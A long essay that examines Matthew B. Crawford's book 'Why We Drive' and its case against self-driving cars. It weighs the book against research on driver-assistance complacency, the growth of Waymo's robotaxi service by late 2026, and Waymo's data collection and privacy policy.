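# Matthew B. Crawford's "Why We Drive" and His Case Against Self-Driving Cars

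## The book, its author and the driverless car in 2020

In *Why We Drive* (2020), the American political philosopher and motorcycle mechanic Matthew B. Crawford defends everyday driving against the prospect that computers will take it over. His main opponents are the technology firms that build driverless cars, especially Google, and the officials who want such cars on the road for safety. *Cultivating the Skills that Freedom Requires in Matthew Crawford’s Why We Drive* (Front Porch Republic, 2020) quotes the book's opening pages, where he sets out to examine driving as a domain of "skill, freedom, and individual responsibility" and to defend it "before it is too late". When he wrote, few people had ever ridden in a car with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, Google's sister company, now carries passengers in such cars in more than a dozen American cities, so readers can compare his account with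 experience.

Crawford, a Californian born in 1965, started out as an electrician's helper and took a degree in physics. When the degree didn't lead to a job in physics, he did electrical work illegally; in Racket News' *America's Next Motorcycle Philosopher?*, he recalls that his fliers read "Unlicensed but careful." He then earned a doctorate in political philosophy at the University of Chicago. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *The philosopher-mechanic*, he took up motorcycles seriously in Chicago under a well-known mechanic, Fred Cousins. He left a job at a Washington think tank after five months, and later complained that part of the work was making arguments about global warming that suited the oil companies funding the think tank. He then opened a motorcycle repair shop in Richmond, Virginia, and became a fellow of the Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture at the University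 of Virginia. According to UVA Magazine's *the philosopher mechanic*, his first book, *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009), argues that manual work with a tangible result, such as a motorcycle that starts, gives an intellectual satisfaction that office work often lacks. *The World Beyond Your Head* (2015), a book about attention, argues that people become individuals by engaging closely with real things in an age of distraction.

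### The book and its four parts

William Morrow, an imprint of HarperCollins, published *Why We Drive* in the United States on 9 June 2020 with the subtitle *Toward a Philosophy of the Open Road*. The British edition, from Bodley Head, has a more combative subtitle, *On Freedom, Risk and Taking Back Control*. Penguin dates the ebook to 2 July 2020. Crawford had finished writing before the pandemic.

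The book opens with a prelude about losing control of a dirt bike on a mountain trail. Two introductory chapters, "Driving as a Humanism" and "Cars and the Common Good", then lay out the argument, and four parts follow. "Rolling Your Own" is by far the longest, at about 160 of some 450 pages in the edition whose contents Barnes & Noble lists. Much of it is about repairing and keeping old cars. Crawford describes the breakdown of a 1972 Jeepster Commando and the rebuilding of a 1975 Volkswagen Beetle, which had already taken eight years, and he defends old cars against schemes that pay owners to scrap them. His dislike of machines that keep their owners out goes back to his first book, where he wrote that some new cars have "another hood under the hood", a line that *The End of History and the Fast Man* recalls in The New Atlantis. "Rolling Your Own" also contains three chapters that matter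 a great deal to the case against automation: "The Diminishing Returns of Idiot-Proofing as a Design Principle", "Feeling the Road" and "Automation as Moral Reeducation".

"Motor Sport and the Spirit of Play" has the least to do with driverless cars. Crawford reports from a demolition derby, a soap box derby for adults in Portland, Oregon, a hare scramble (a cross-country motorcycle race) in Virginia and a desert race in Nevada. He uses *Homo Ludens*, the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga's 1938 study of play, to explain why people take part. "Self-Government, or Not" makes the political half of his case by examining authority on the road, through the queue at the licensing office, Crawford's own speeding tickets, road rage, and rival ideas of what makes traffic rational. "Meet the New Boss" attacks Google directly, in three chapters that run from Street View, the company's photographic map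 of the world's streets, to the cars Google might build. Crawford takes much of his picture of Silicon Valley there from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019).

Crawford argues that driving is one of the few ordinary activities in which people still use bodily skill, judge risks for themselves and work out right of way with strangers, and that a people that gives up such practice becomes less fit to govern itself. He objects that driverless cars would hand control over movement to a few technology firms that profit from knowing where people go and from filling the time they no longer spend driving. In his view, the safety argument for driverless cars rests on the assumption that people are incompetent. He also argues that each device that takes over a task from drivers weakens their skill and attention, which then becomes the reason for the next device.

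### The book as a piece of writing

Reviewers liked the book's prose better than its construction. In *The freedom of driving* (2020), an admiring review in the New Statesman, Bryan Appleyard called the book "strange and absorbing". He remarked that almost all the intellectual content comes in the first 50 pages, and that most of the rest is "the real thing": hot-rodding, getting lost, racing in the desert. This is a fair description of how the book reads, but its arguments continue long after the opening. In the Barnes & Noble listing, the chapters on idiot-proofing and automation begin well past page 100, and the ones on Google begin at page 379. Appleyard's own review draws on material about touch screens, speed cameras and smart cities that goes well beyond an introduction.

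Crawford admits, as Appleyard notes, that the book's tone is uneven. He writes that he found it necessary to use arguments, stories and observations that are "wildly different in kind", some of them "highly personal". The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books, who quotes this passage, reads the "Toward" in the subtitle literally and treats the detours as part of a road trip. Other reviewers were less patient. Kirkus Reviews praised Crawford's "easy and wide-ranging erudition" and thought that even people with no interest in cars would enjoy the book, but found the account of rebuilding a Volkswagen engine, with its diagrams, too detailed.

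Two newspapers called the Observer reviewed the book. Tim Adams, in London's Observer, called it "a vivid and heartfelt manifesto", according to the extracts on Penguin's page for *Why We Drive*. Publishers choose extracts to sell books, so these would leave out any reservations Adams had. Lauren Hakimi, in New York's Observer, was less enthusiastic. In *‘Why We Drive’ Takes Aim at Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), she complains that some sections could be books of their own, that chapters sometimes stop before their point is clear, and that the stories seem "arranged haphazardly". The Guardian's reviewer, Jack Stilgoe, compared the middle of the book to a drive with a "hyperactive, unreliable uncle", but granted that the book has a "big and important argument" and some terrific moments. The complaint about structure is fair, because the argument is spread across chapters more than 300 pages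 apart and readers have to work out some of the links between them.

Crawford discussed driverless cars again in an interview with Freddie Sayers of the website UnHerd on 4 October 2023 (Crawford, 2023), after taking a driverless ride in San Francisco. He also discussed them in the Racket News interview, which is undated but mentions that the fiftieth-anniversary edition of Robert Pirsig's 1974 novel *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* had just come out, placing it around 2024. By then he was also writing a newsletter, Archedelia, which included a three-part series on modern car culture.

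### Driver assistance and driverless cars

*Why We Drive* deals with two kinds of machine, and some of its arguments fit only one of them. The first, driver assistance, takes over part of the driving while a person remains responsible for all of it. The Claremont Review of Books follows Crawford's account of how it developed. Ordinary cruise control holds a speed the driver sets. Adaptive cruise control also slows the car when the one ahead slows, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect a likely collision. Lane keeping steers the car back when it drifts. Each addition leaves the driver with less to do and makes it harder to step in quickly, which is the driver's one remaining duty.

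A driverless car has no person ready to take over, so it must either handle a difficult situation itself or stop, and everyone inside is a passenger. The finding that drivers on cruise control grow sleepy and react late is therefore evidence against driver assistance, but it is little evidence about a car in which nobody needs to stay awake. A company such as Waymo could even cite it as a reason to skip driver assistance and go straight to driverless cars. Crawford answers that assistance leads to the driverless car anyway, because automation has a "totalizing" logic. In his view, once a system does most of the driving, any remaining human judgment looks like a fault to remove.

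Product names can blur the line between cars that drive themselves and cars that need human supervision. Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving that a human has to supervise, and for a long time its "Robotaxi" service also relied on human supervision. DSHR's Blog (2026) recounts that Tesla acknowledged in comments to California's utilities regulator in February 2026 that the service still used human drivers in the cars as well as remote operators. In Austin, Texas, the human sat in the passenger seat or followed in another car. Tesla removed the monitors from its Austin cars in June 2026, according to Wellborn (2026) in *Waymo Already Won*, a personal newsletter whose title suggests it favors Waymo. Wellborn put the fleet at roughly twenty vehicles.

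A driverless car could be privately owned, but Waymo runs its cars only in fleets. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), an article in the Southern California Law Review, observes that "automated vehicle" has therefore come to mean nearly the same thing as "robotaxi". The article adds that travelling in something one does not operate is very old. Passengers do so in trains and streetcars, and lifts have long run without attendants. Today's robotaxis compete most directly with taxis and Uber. They do not yet offer motorists a replacement for the cars they own, which is the exchange Crawford most fears.

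### Robotaxis in 2020 and in late 2026

When the book came out, driverless cars were far behind the forecasts. According to Vanity Fair, Elon Musk had pledged in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis in service by 2020, but it had none. That July, Mind Matters (2020) predicted more cautiously that automated taxis would come first to big, well-mapped cities, and that cars able to drive anywhere, including on gravel roads, would take a long time. Appleyard, reviewing the book in June, corrected himself mid-sentence about what a Waymo "is – or, rather, will be".

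Driverless taxi service was limited in 2020. Waymo had been carrying selected riders around the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, and in October, four months after the American edition of the book came out, it opened fully driverless rides there to the general public. In San Francisco, companies had only begun testing cars without a driver by December, when Streetsblog (2020) reported that local cyclists and planners were calling on the firms to share their data. A robotaxi could therefore take a paying passenger only within one mapped area of wide, sunny streets. Because Crawford was arguing against a technology that was still a prototype, he had to base much of what he said about life with driverless cars on the companies' stated ambitions.

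By September 2026 Waymo's service had reached 14 cities, most recently Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026) and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo admitted riders gradually at first, but on 14 October it dropped the waiting list in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where anyone can now download the app and hail a car (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Two weeks later it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

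Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, with smaller fleets elsewhere. Herger reproduces these estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), the German version of his post. They add up to at least 3,600 cars, in a country with some 280 million registered vehicles.

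The most reliable count of rides comes from California, where companies must report to the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month so far, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard adds that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. In June, Wellborn put the national figure at more than half a million paid rides a week. Herger's title gives four million trips a month, with a question mark, but that looks too high. If Waymo's cars in other states were as busy as those in San Francisco and Los Angeles, the national total for September would be about 2.6 million, or some 600,000 a week.

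Waymo has Chinese competitors outside the United States, and it has plans for Tokyo and London. O'Malley (2026) reported in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* that Waymo was still testing in London in mid-October 2026, alongside the British firm Wayve and China's Baidu. Wayve had begun taking passengers there in September, with a safety driver in each car.

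## Driving as a skill and a form of self-government

Crawford thinks someone who hails a robotaxi gives up a good deal more than the controls. His argument begins with the feel of a good car and ends with what a democracy needs from its citizens. That conclusion depends on all the claims he makes in between about practice, virtue and trust.

Crawford starts from simple tools such as the bicycle, which he said in his 2023 interview becomes "almost like a prosthetic" because it seems to move as part of the rider's body. He believes a car can work the same way, especially a light and fairly primitive one, because it responds directly and lets the driver feel the road. According to The New Atlantis, he calls this a "disappearing act" in the book, meaning that the driver stops noticing the machine.

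An Audi RS3 gave Crawford the opposite feeling. The car has 400 horsepower and reaches 62 miles an hour in 3.7 seconds, but even in its most aggressive driving mode he "could not connect with the car". The gearshift paddles seemed to him "mere logic gates", and he felt that his commands had to wait until "the committee next convenes". He admits that he might have developed more feel for the car over time, an important concession because he was comparing one test drive with Volkswagens he had known for years. He was also driving the Audi himself, so his complaint applies to many ordinary new cars as well as self-driving ones.

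Crawford thinks people develop character as they do driving skill, through long practice, and lose it when they stop practicing. "Virtue is more like a skill," he writes. On this view, which goes back to Aristotle, people don't become brave or self-controlled just by agreeing that it would be good to be so. Tocqueville21's *The Open Road* (2020) argues that mastery also requires that something can go wrong, so drivers can master driving only if they are able to make mistakes.

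Crawford links driving skill to politics through confidence. Drivers may be free to override an automated system, but he observes that doing so takes assertiveness, because the presumption always favours the system. People who trust their own skill and understand what is happening can manage it. Others fall into a habit of deference, which he expects to spread beyond driving as "automaticity becomes a political mood".

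Driving also depends on trust. On a narrow road at night, each driver relies on oncoming strangers to stay on their side of the line. In a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, Crawford writes that a people worthy of democracy consists of individuals who can govern their own behaviour and "have therefore earned their fellow citizens' trust". He wants citizens to grant one another a "presumption of individual competence". Joshua Pauling, reviewing the book for Front Porch Republic, gives a small example from Charlotte, North Carolina. His manual pickup truck lags briefly when he changes gear, and at one stoplight the driver behind gestured at him. At the next light, the same driver left him a bit more room.

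### Rats, junctions and a desert race

At the University of Richmond, Kelly Lambert and the cognitive psychologist L. Elizabeth Crawford, Matthew Crawford's wife, taught rats to drive miniature cars. According to Edsall (2020) in *Bookshelf*, Matthew Crawford sees "a clear upshot for human beings" in this work. In the 2023 interview, he cited Lambert's idea of effort-driven rewards, that people evolved to secure their living by their own effort and so grow anxious and depressed when everything becomes effortless. The experiment supports the first step of his argument, since it shows that even a small mammal can learn to move about by controlling a strange machine. But it is weak evidence about commuters, who can find effort elsewhere, for example by gardening or cycling.

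Crawford uses London's black-cab drivers as his example of people with a skill that takes years to build. To get a licence, they must memorise thousands of streets, which is known as learning the Knowledge, while an Uber driver can follow directions on a phone. Crawford admits that he uses satellite navigation "all the time", although he thinks it makes people turn their brains off.

Two junctions show what Crawford means by the social intelligence of drivers. At a chaotic-looking intersection in Rome, rush-hour traffic flows because every driver pays sharp attention and anticipates the others. The Claremont reviewer adds that this "may be safer and more efficient" than anything a computer could devise. That may be true, but people can still be injured where traffic flows well, and only accident counts would settle the matter. One of Google's early test cars got stuck at a four-way stop because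 it waited for the other drivers to halt completely, and they kept creeping forward, as people do. Pauling adds that someone had rear-ended the autonomous vehicle in almost two-thirds of the collisions that California recorded for such vehicles in 2018. Jack Stewart of Wired suspected that the cars were braking in ways the drivers behind did not expect.

The four-way stop example is out of date as a claim about what machines can't do, because Waymo could not run its present service in California with cars that froze at four-way stops. The example still supports a point about passengers, who get no practice at handling a junction however well the car does it.

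Crawford finds an example of people governing themselves in Caliente, Nevada, where a club called the Southern Nevada Off Road Enthusiasts runs a 250-mile desert race. At a meeting beforehand, the organisers go through the wildlife rules and the places with little room to pass. They also set a strict speed limit to protect the community along the course and rely on the racers' honour to enforce it. The club's long friendship with the people of Caliente depends on the racers obeying that limit.

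Crawford interprets the race using the ideas of Alexis de Tocqueville, the Frenchman who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832 and concluded that Americans learned self-government by forming associations. Such groups also check the central power, which in Crawford's view may now be "an apparatus of techno-capitalism" rather than a state. The race illustrates Tocqueville's point well, but the racers chose to take part and want the event to continue, which gives them a reason to behave well that strangers on a motorway lack. The racers also keep the town safe through restraint, when their skill would let them go much faster.

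### How each automated function creates the need for the next

Crawford argues that automating even a small part of driving does some harm because it deprives drivers of practice, and that the harm compounds. Drivers who leave their speed to cruise control react late when traffic slows. Adaptive cruise control corrects for this but leaves them less prepared for a sudden stop, so engineers add automatic braking. They then add lane keeping for drivers who drift because they have so little to do. The assumption that drivers are incompetent becomes, in his phrase, "progressively self-fulfilling".

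Dave Sikkema's account of a family drive from Texas to Ontario, in Comment's *Being Driven by Our Cars* (2026), fits this pattern only in part. Sikkema tended to set cruise control at a high speed and forget it when traffic slowed. His new minivan's adaptive cruise control corrected this problem, which the simpler system had helped to cause. But he also drifted out of his lane whenever he talked while driving, a habit that automation had not caused. His wife used to put a hand on his shoulder to bring him back, and the lane-keeping system replaced her reminders.

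The Tocqueville21 reviewer notes that Crawford accepts antilock brakes and stability control, which leave the driver in charge. Yet even these aids can change how people drive. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, cite a 1997 study in which drivers with antilock brakes followed the car ahead more closely. This makes it harder to tell which aids serve a driver's skill and which undermine it.

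Crawford cites "The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving", a 2016 article on alarms and attention by Steve Casner, Ed Hutchins and Don Norman in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They warn that some drivers will listen for alerts instead of watching the road, as airline pilots sometimes wait for the altitude alarm instead of monitoring their altitude. They also argue that people are bad at staying vigilant when nothing happens for long periods. A driver needs at least ten seconds to notice that something is wrong and work out what, and at 60 miles an hour the car covers about 900 feet in that time. Pilots can take minutes, but at cruising altitude they usually have that long to respond.

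The three authors later corrected one of their examples, a 1988 Airbus crash at an air show. They had blamed it on a struggle between the crew and the automation, but the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly. Their argument does not depend on this example. More awkwardly for Crawford, Norman draws a different lesson from the same evidence. He considers automation most dangerous when a task is mostly but not fully automated, and in 2015 he published an article subtitled "We Need Automation Sooner, Not Later".

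### Lapses of attention and lasting loss of skill

Newer experiments support the warning about attention. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people complete five 25-minute drives in a Munich simulator, a day or two apart. The car steered and controlled its own speed on city streets while the driver's job was to watch. It warned anyone who looked away for more than five seconds at a stretch, or for a total of ten seconds within half a minute. Late in the final drive, the car failed to slow for a 10 km/h speed limit sign and headed for a construction barrier without warning. At normal speed, the driver had just under six seconds between passing the sign and hitting the barrier.

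Of the 22 drivers who had used only a faultless system, 19 reacted after passing the sign. Eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two crashed. The other 23 drivers had received five takeover requests on every drive, and they reacted faster. Fifteen reacted after passing the sign, four came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one crashed. The regular requests seem to have kept drivers alert, much as Crawford would predict. But no group drove unaided, so the experiment can't show how many people would have reacted late anyway. Most of the participants were also young men.

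Drivers behave in similar ways on real roads. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed 29 people for four weeks. In the second fortnight, drivers using a system that combined adaptive cruise control with lane centring were more likely to be distracted, or to have both hands off the wheel, than when they drove unaided. Two of the three groups had got worse since the first fortnight, and the third had been inattentive from the start. Drivers may not notice the change in themselves. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a simulator study at Macquarie University in Australia in which people using automation rated their own awareness higher than active drivers rated theirs, but took longer to react to hazards.

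*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, an on-road study lasting six to eight weeks, found no significant change in how often people switched the automation on.

All these experiments measured what people do while the system is running. To show a lasting loss of skill, researchers would need to test people driving unaided before and after months of assistance. The closest evidence is much weaker. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers, some of whom felt that their skills had declined, mostly at parking. One man's wife borrowed a car without a reversing camera and found that she could no longer reverse into a space as she used to. They also cite a 2019 experiment in which people who had used lane keeping kept taking long glances away from the road after returning to manual control. This suggests an effect that lasts after the system is switched off,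 though more on attention than on handling. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reports interviews with Tesla owners who described discomfort in ordinary cars. One was so frightened on a road trip in a friend's car that they felt unable to look away from the road, though this may have made them a safer driver.

The pattern is clearer in aviation. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which draws on a 2014 study led by Casner, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. This fits poorly with Crawford's emphasis on bodily skill, but it may support his larger case, since judgment is closer to what citizens need than steering is.

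All of this concerns driver assistance. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV observes that in fully automated vehicles, driving skill would in theory no longer matter and nobody would need a licence. The problem remains for the safety drivers who supervise robotaxis during testing because, as an article from Bangor University points out, they get less practice the better the car drives. Ordinary passengers who never drove would lose the skill more completely than any user of lane keeping, but their safety would no longer depend on it. Whether that loss matters would then depend on what driving is worth in itself and what it does for character, and nobody can settle that with a simulator.

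### The case for being a passenger

Many people would give up the skill gladly. Douthat (2026), in *Why Are We Still Driving?*, put the case for the open road to Andrew Miller, who co-wrote *The End of Driving*. Besides the lives that safer cars might save, Miller stressed the attention that driving consumes, and he spoke of giving Americans back hundreds of millions of hours a year. That figure is far too low. Norman puts American driving at almost three trillion miles a year, which would take some 50 billion hours even at a steady 60 miles an hour. Miller said that, as "a good liberal", he doesn't prescribe a vision of the good life, and that people could use the time to read The New York Times or play Candy Crush.

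Miller thinks people should decide for themselves how to use their time, while Crawford thinks habits shape the people making those decisions. Crawford also doubts that the hours freed from driving would become real leisure, because Americans "tend to fill up everything". He may be right, but driving in a traffic jam doesn't exercise much virtue either. A driverless car would also give people too old or too ill to drive some of the independence that Crawford values.

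Crawford defends his focus on racers by arguing that enthusiasts bring out the appeal that driving has for everyone. Racers show what driving can be at its best, but they are a poor guide to how driving feels to someone who commutes an hour each way in heavy traffic. Even the admiring New Atlantis reviewer grants that many drivers prefer the car of the future to today's.

Crawford has conceded part of this. In the 2023 interview he described a "revulsion" at being carried around passively, like the bloated humans in the film *WALL-E* who ride in hovering chairs and stare at screens. But when Freddie Sayers said that many people don't enjoy driving, Crawford replied that he felt the force of the argument, and that on some occasions "I would totally want the option of a driverless car." Someone who takes a robotaxi home from a party and drives on other days keeps in practice. The concession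 therefore narrows his target to a world in which driverless cars displace driving, whether by law or by cost. Miller doesn't expect that everywhere soon. He thinks robotaxis will be normal in North American cities by about 2035, but sees no near-term future for them in rural America.

### From the wheel to citizenship

Crawford's argument is weakest where it moves from skill at driving to fitness for self-government. Driving is plainly neither necessary for democracy nor enough to produce it. Tocqueville described self-governing Americans half a century before anyone built a practical car. India holds the world's largest elections, although fewer than one household in ten owns a car. Most households in Manhattan don't own one either, and nobody has shown that their members make worse citizens than people in the suburbs. Saudis depend heavily on cars but do not elect their government.

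Crawford can fall back on the more modest claim that, in a country built around the car, driving is one of the few demanding activities most adults share, so losing it would leave a gap unless something else filled it. This is plausible, but other things do fill it in places where few people drive. Crawford himself admires Jane Jacobs's *The Death and Life of Great American Cities*, a classic account of how city streets work as social places. Much of the life she describes takes place on the sidewalk, where pedestrians, like drivers, have to read strangers and make room for them.

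A driver can also have skill without self-restraint. Crawford writes about his own speeding tickets, and very good drivers may be the most tempted to drive in ways that frighten everybody else. If driving well made people considerate, the best drivers should be the most considerate, and he offers no evidence that they are.

The New Atlantis reviewer suggests a different link between cars and citizenship. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who grew up in Long Beach, California, argued in 1967 that cars had given the young men around him "a feeling of property" and a sense of responsibility. They got these largely from owning old Fords and working on them in the driveway. This link is more convincing than one based on steering, because an owner has to look after something and live with the results. A privately owned driverless car might preserve a little of that responsibility if its owner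 could open it up and understand it. A robotaxi passenger doesn't own or repair the car, and the company that runs it sets the terms of the ride.

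## Whether driverless cars are a surveillance business

One of those terms is that the company records the ride. In Crawford's view, Google wants driverless cars mainly to watch people as they travel, learn their habits and sell access to them. Appleyard centred his New Statesman review on this charge, calling Google "an advertising company, nothing more, nothing less". That is a narrow reading of a book whose Google chapters fill about 70 pages, but the charge is the easiest of Crawford's to check because Waymo publishes a list of what it collects.

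### One ride in Zuboff's theory

The charge that driverless cars are a surveillance business draws on the work of Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard Business School professor. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she argues that people now supply raw material to firms such as Google. These firms offer a useful service, record what people do while they use it, and keep more of the record than the service needs. Zuboff calls the excess behavioural surplus. The firms use it to predict what people will do next, and sell the predictions to other businesses. In his 2019 essay for American Affairs, *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy*, Crawford uses her account to correct the old saying that people who use free websites are the product, since the product is the predictions about them.

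Suppose a woman takes a robotaxi from her home to a physiotherapy clinic every Tuesday at nine. The company needs both addresses to get her there. If the company also uses the record of her trip to find a better place to stop next week, the data improves her own service and isn't surplus. It becomes surplus when the company uses it to infer that she is probably injured, will make the same trip next Tuesday, and will pass a pharmacy on the way home. The pharmacy might pay to show her an offer on the cabin screen, and an insurer might pay to learn about the injury.

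In Zuboff's theory, the most valuable predictions are the ones a firm can help make true. A robotaxi operator might suggest a stop at the pharmacy and charge the pharmacy for the visit. Zuboff's own example is the phone game Pokémon Go. Businesses paid its maker, a company that began inside Google, to send players to their doors.

### The commute, the map and the code

Crawford also argues that driverless cars would let technology firms profit from commuting time. They get little from people driving to work now, because drivers can't watch a screen. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Soul of the Machine* (2023), he warns that firms would make sure a commuter's "precious fifty-two minutes" were "auctioned off to the highest bidder", and that they would use the record of people's movements to develop "a deep, proprietary science of steering your behavior". One of his examples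 is the Volvo Concept 26, a car design with "create" and "relax" cabin modes. According to a piece in Compact, he expects the owner to spend the time "irritably sifting through offers".

However, advertisers already reach drivers through radio and billboards, and train passengers through their phones. Robotaxi passengers will probably look at their phones too. Google would gain from that extra screen time no matter who owned the car. This gives it a reason to welcome driverless cars, but doesn't explain why it would spend billions building its own.

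Crawford's argument about maps comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott argued that governments had to make people "legible" before they could control them closely. They drew up land registers and imposed fixed surnames so that officials could tax or conscript people they had never met. Crawford thinks Google is doing something similar to streets. Its Street View cars photographed what anyone could see from the road, but they also picked up data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks. Google admitted this in 2010 and called it a mistake, while Current Affairs' *Putting the ‘Capitalism’ in ‘Surveillance Capitalism’* (2021) calls it covert theft.

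Scott also warned that a map leaves out most of what residents know, and that planners who rely on it tend to change the place to fit the map. Crawford expects technology firms to do the same to cities, although he grants that their data could help manage traffic, collect waste and predict electricity demand.

Crawford's largest claim, about government, is that a city rebuilt for driverless cars would run on what he calls an "urban operating system", which would manage everything from parking to police protection. He said in 2023 that technology firms would keep the code secret, because the smart city's profitability depends on owning it. He contrasts this with a court, where a judge has to explain a decision to the people it affects. In machine learning, even the programmers often can't reconstruct how the system reached its result.

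Crawford made the same argument to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2021, in testimony adapted as *Defying the Data Priests* in The New Atlantis. The hearing was about smart homes, and his main example was a bed with a sixteen-page privacy policy. The testimony contains nothing about cars, so it is evidence only of his general view of technology firms.

If Crawford is right that nobody can tell from the code why a car made a decision, publishing the code would do little for voters. They can still judge what the cars do. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, California requires companies to give regulators detailed data on each ride and each ride request. Waymo has also expanded on ordinary streets, alongside human drivers, without any city having to be rebuilt around its software.

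### What became of Toronto and Uber

In the American Affairs essay, Crawford used Toronto as his example of a city run by a technology firm. Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs planned a waterfront district there with sensors throughout, and he argued that the project made business sense only if the company owned the data. Residents and privacy experts fought the plan. In 2019 the public waterfront agency confined it to 12 acres and took the lead on privacy rules. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, a month before *Why We Drive* came out, and blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Crawford was right that Google's parent company wanted to help run part of a city. But he expected such firms to escape democratic control, and in Toronto a public agency had reduced the plan before the pandemic began.

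Crawford's prediction about Uber has come closer to the truth. According to Appleyard, Crawford thinks Uber used investors' money to sell rides below cost so that it could dominate the market and then replace its drivers with driverless cars. Uber did later raise fares, and it made its first annual operating profit in 2023. Lyft is now its only large rival in most American cities. But Uber sold its driverless-car division in December 2020 and still depends on human drivers. In 2025 it began offering Waymo's driverless cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta, so its drivers may still lose work to them.

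### What Waymo records

Crawford's charge combines three claims: that driverless cars collect a great deal of data, that the data feeds advertising or prediction, and that companies build the cars more for this income than for fares. Waymo's own privacy policy, updated on 25 August, confirms the first claim (Waymo, 2026). The company collects the pickup and drop-off points, the route, the phone's location during the trip and video of the cabin. It records cabin sound only during calls with support staff or when a passenger turns the microphones on. Waymo keeps the trip history for as long as the account stays active, and if another company bought Waymo, the buyer could receive all of it.

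Waymo says on its help page *Cameras inside the car* that the microphones are for assisting passengers and the outside cameras are for seeing things like traffic lights. It also says it doesn't design its systems to identify individuals from this data. Some recording is hard to avoid in a driverless car, because there is no driver to notice if a passenger collapses.

The cameras also let Waymo enforce its rules. InsideEVs reported that when five friends squeezed into one of its cars on Halloween, a support worker told them over the speaker that the car's nearly 30 cameras had shown there were too many of them. The car pulled over until one of them got out. A taxi driver would probably also have refused to carry all five, but would not have kept a video of them.

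Police want the recordings as well. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her*, citing the Guardian, says that Waymo had received at least nine search warrants for footage. In November 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company considers only formal legal requests, such as warrants and court orders, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process*. Waymo seems to follow this policy. Focal News' *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) draws on police records from the Phoenix area, where officers investigating hit-and-runs have repeatedly asked Waymo for video and received nothing.

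But Waymo can also go to the police itself. In July 2026 it disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and called the police because two 15-year-old passengers were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns out of it. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) quotes the police's subsequent Facebook post: "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" Many parents would be glad of the call, but the case supports Crawford's point about remote control, since Waymo watched the passengers, judged their behaviour and ended the trip from outside the car.

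### Advertising and the link with Google

There is some evidence that this data feeds advertising, but it is limited. Waymo's policy allows it to "share" and "sell" identifiers, such as email addresses, and records of online and in-app activity to advertising partners, including social media platforms. Waymo puts those verbs in quotation marks because California law counts some exchanges as sales even when no money changes hands. Many companies with apps share data this way to advertise themselves. According to Waymo's *Do not sell or share my data*, passengers can opt out using a switch in the app's account menu, but their choice covers only that app and device.

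Another part of the policy comes closer to Zuboff's theory. Waymo infers things about passengers, such as which places they visit often, and may use these inferences to personalise the ads they see in its products. It could therefore show the woman in the example a pharmacy offer without giving the pharmacy her name. Waymo would be using a prediction about her for advertising, although it would keep the prediction and sell only the ad space.

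In April 2025 the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found an unreleased Waymo privacy page. TechSpot reported that the page described training generative AI on cabin video linked to passengers' identities, and sharing rider data to tailor ads. PYMNTS's *Waymo Denies Plan to Use Robotaxis' Interior Cameras to Personalize Ads* reports Waymo's reply that it had no plans to use the cabin data for targeted ads. The current policy mostly fits that denial. Its section for Europe specifies which data Waymo uses for advertising, and cabin video is not included. The general section is looser because it allows inferences from all the data Waymo gathers, including cabin video. Waymo could therefore start using cabin video for targeted ads without rewriting much of its policy.

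Waymo also says that it operates independently from Google and won't give Google passengers' personal information, with three exceptions. It may share the information if the passenger consents, if Google is providing a service to Waymo, or for any purpose for which it shares data with other companies, including tailoring ads. Most passengers need a Google account to book a ride. In July 2026 Waymo introduced a cabin interface that runs on Google's AI model Gemini, according to Ubergizmo's *Waymo Unveils Gemini AI And Redesigned Rider Interface* (2026). What a passenger says to Gemini could easily fall under one of the exceptions. This doesn't prove that ride data reaches Google's advertising business, but it does make Waymo's promise of separation weaker than it first sounds.

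### Fares and the motive

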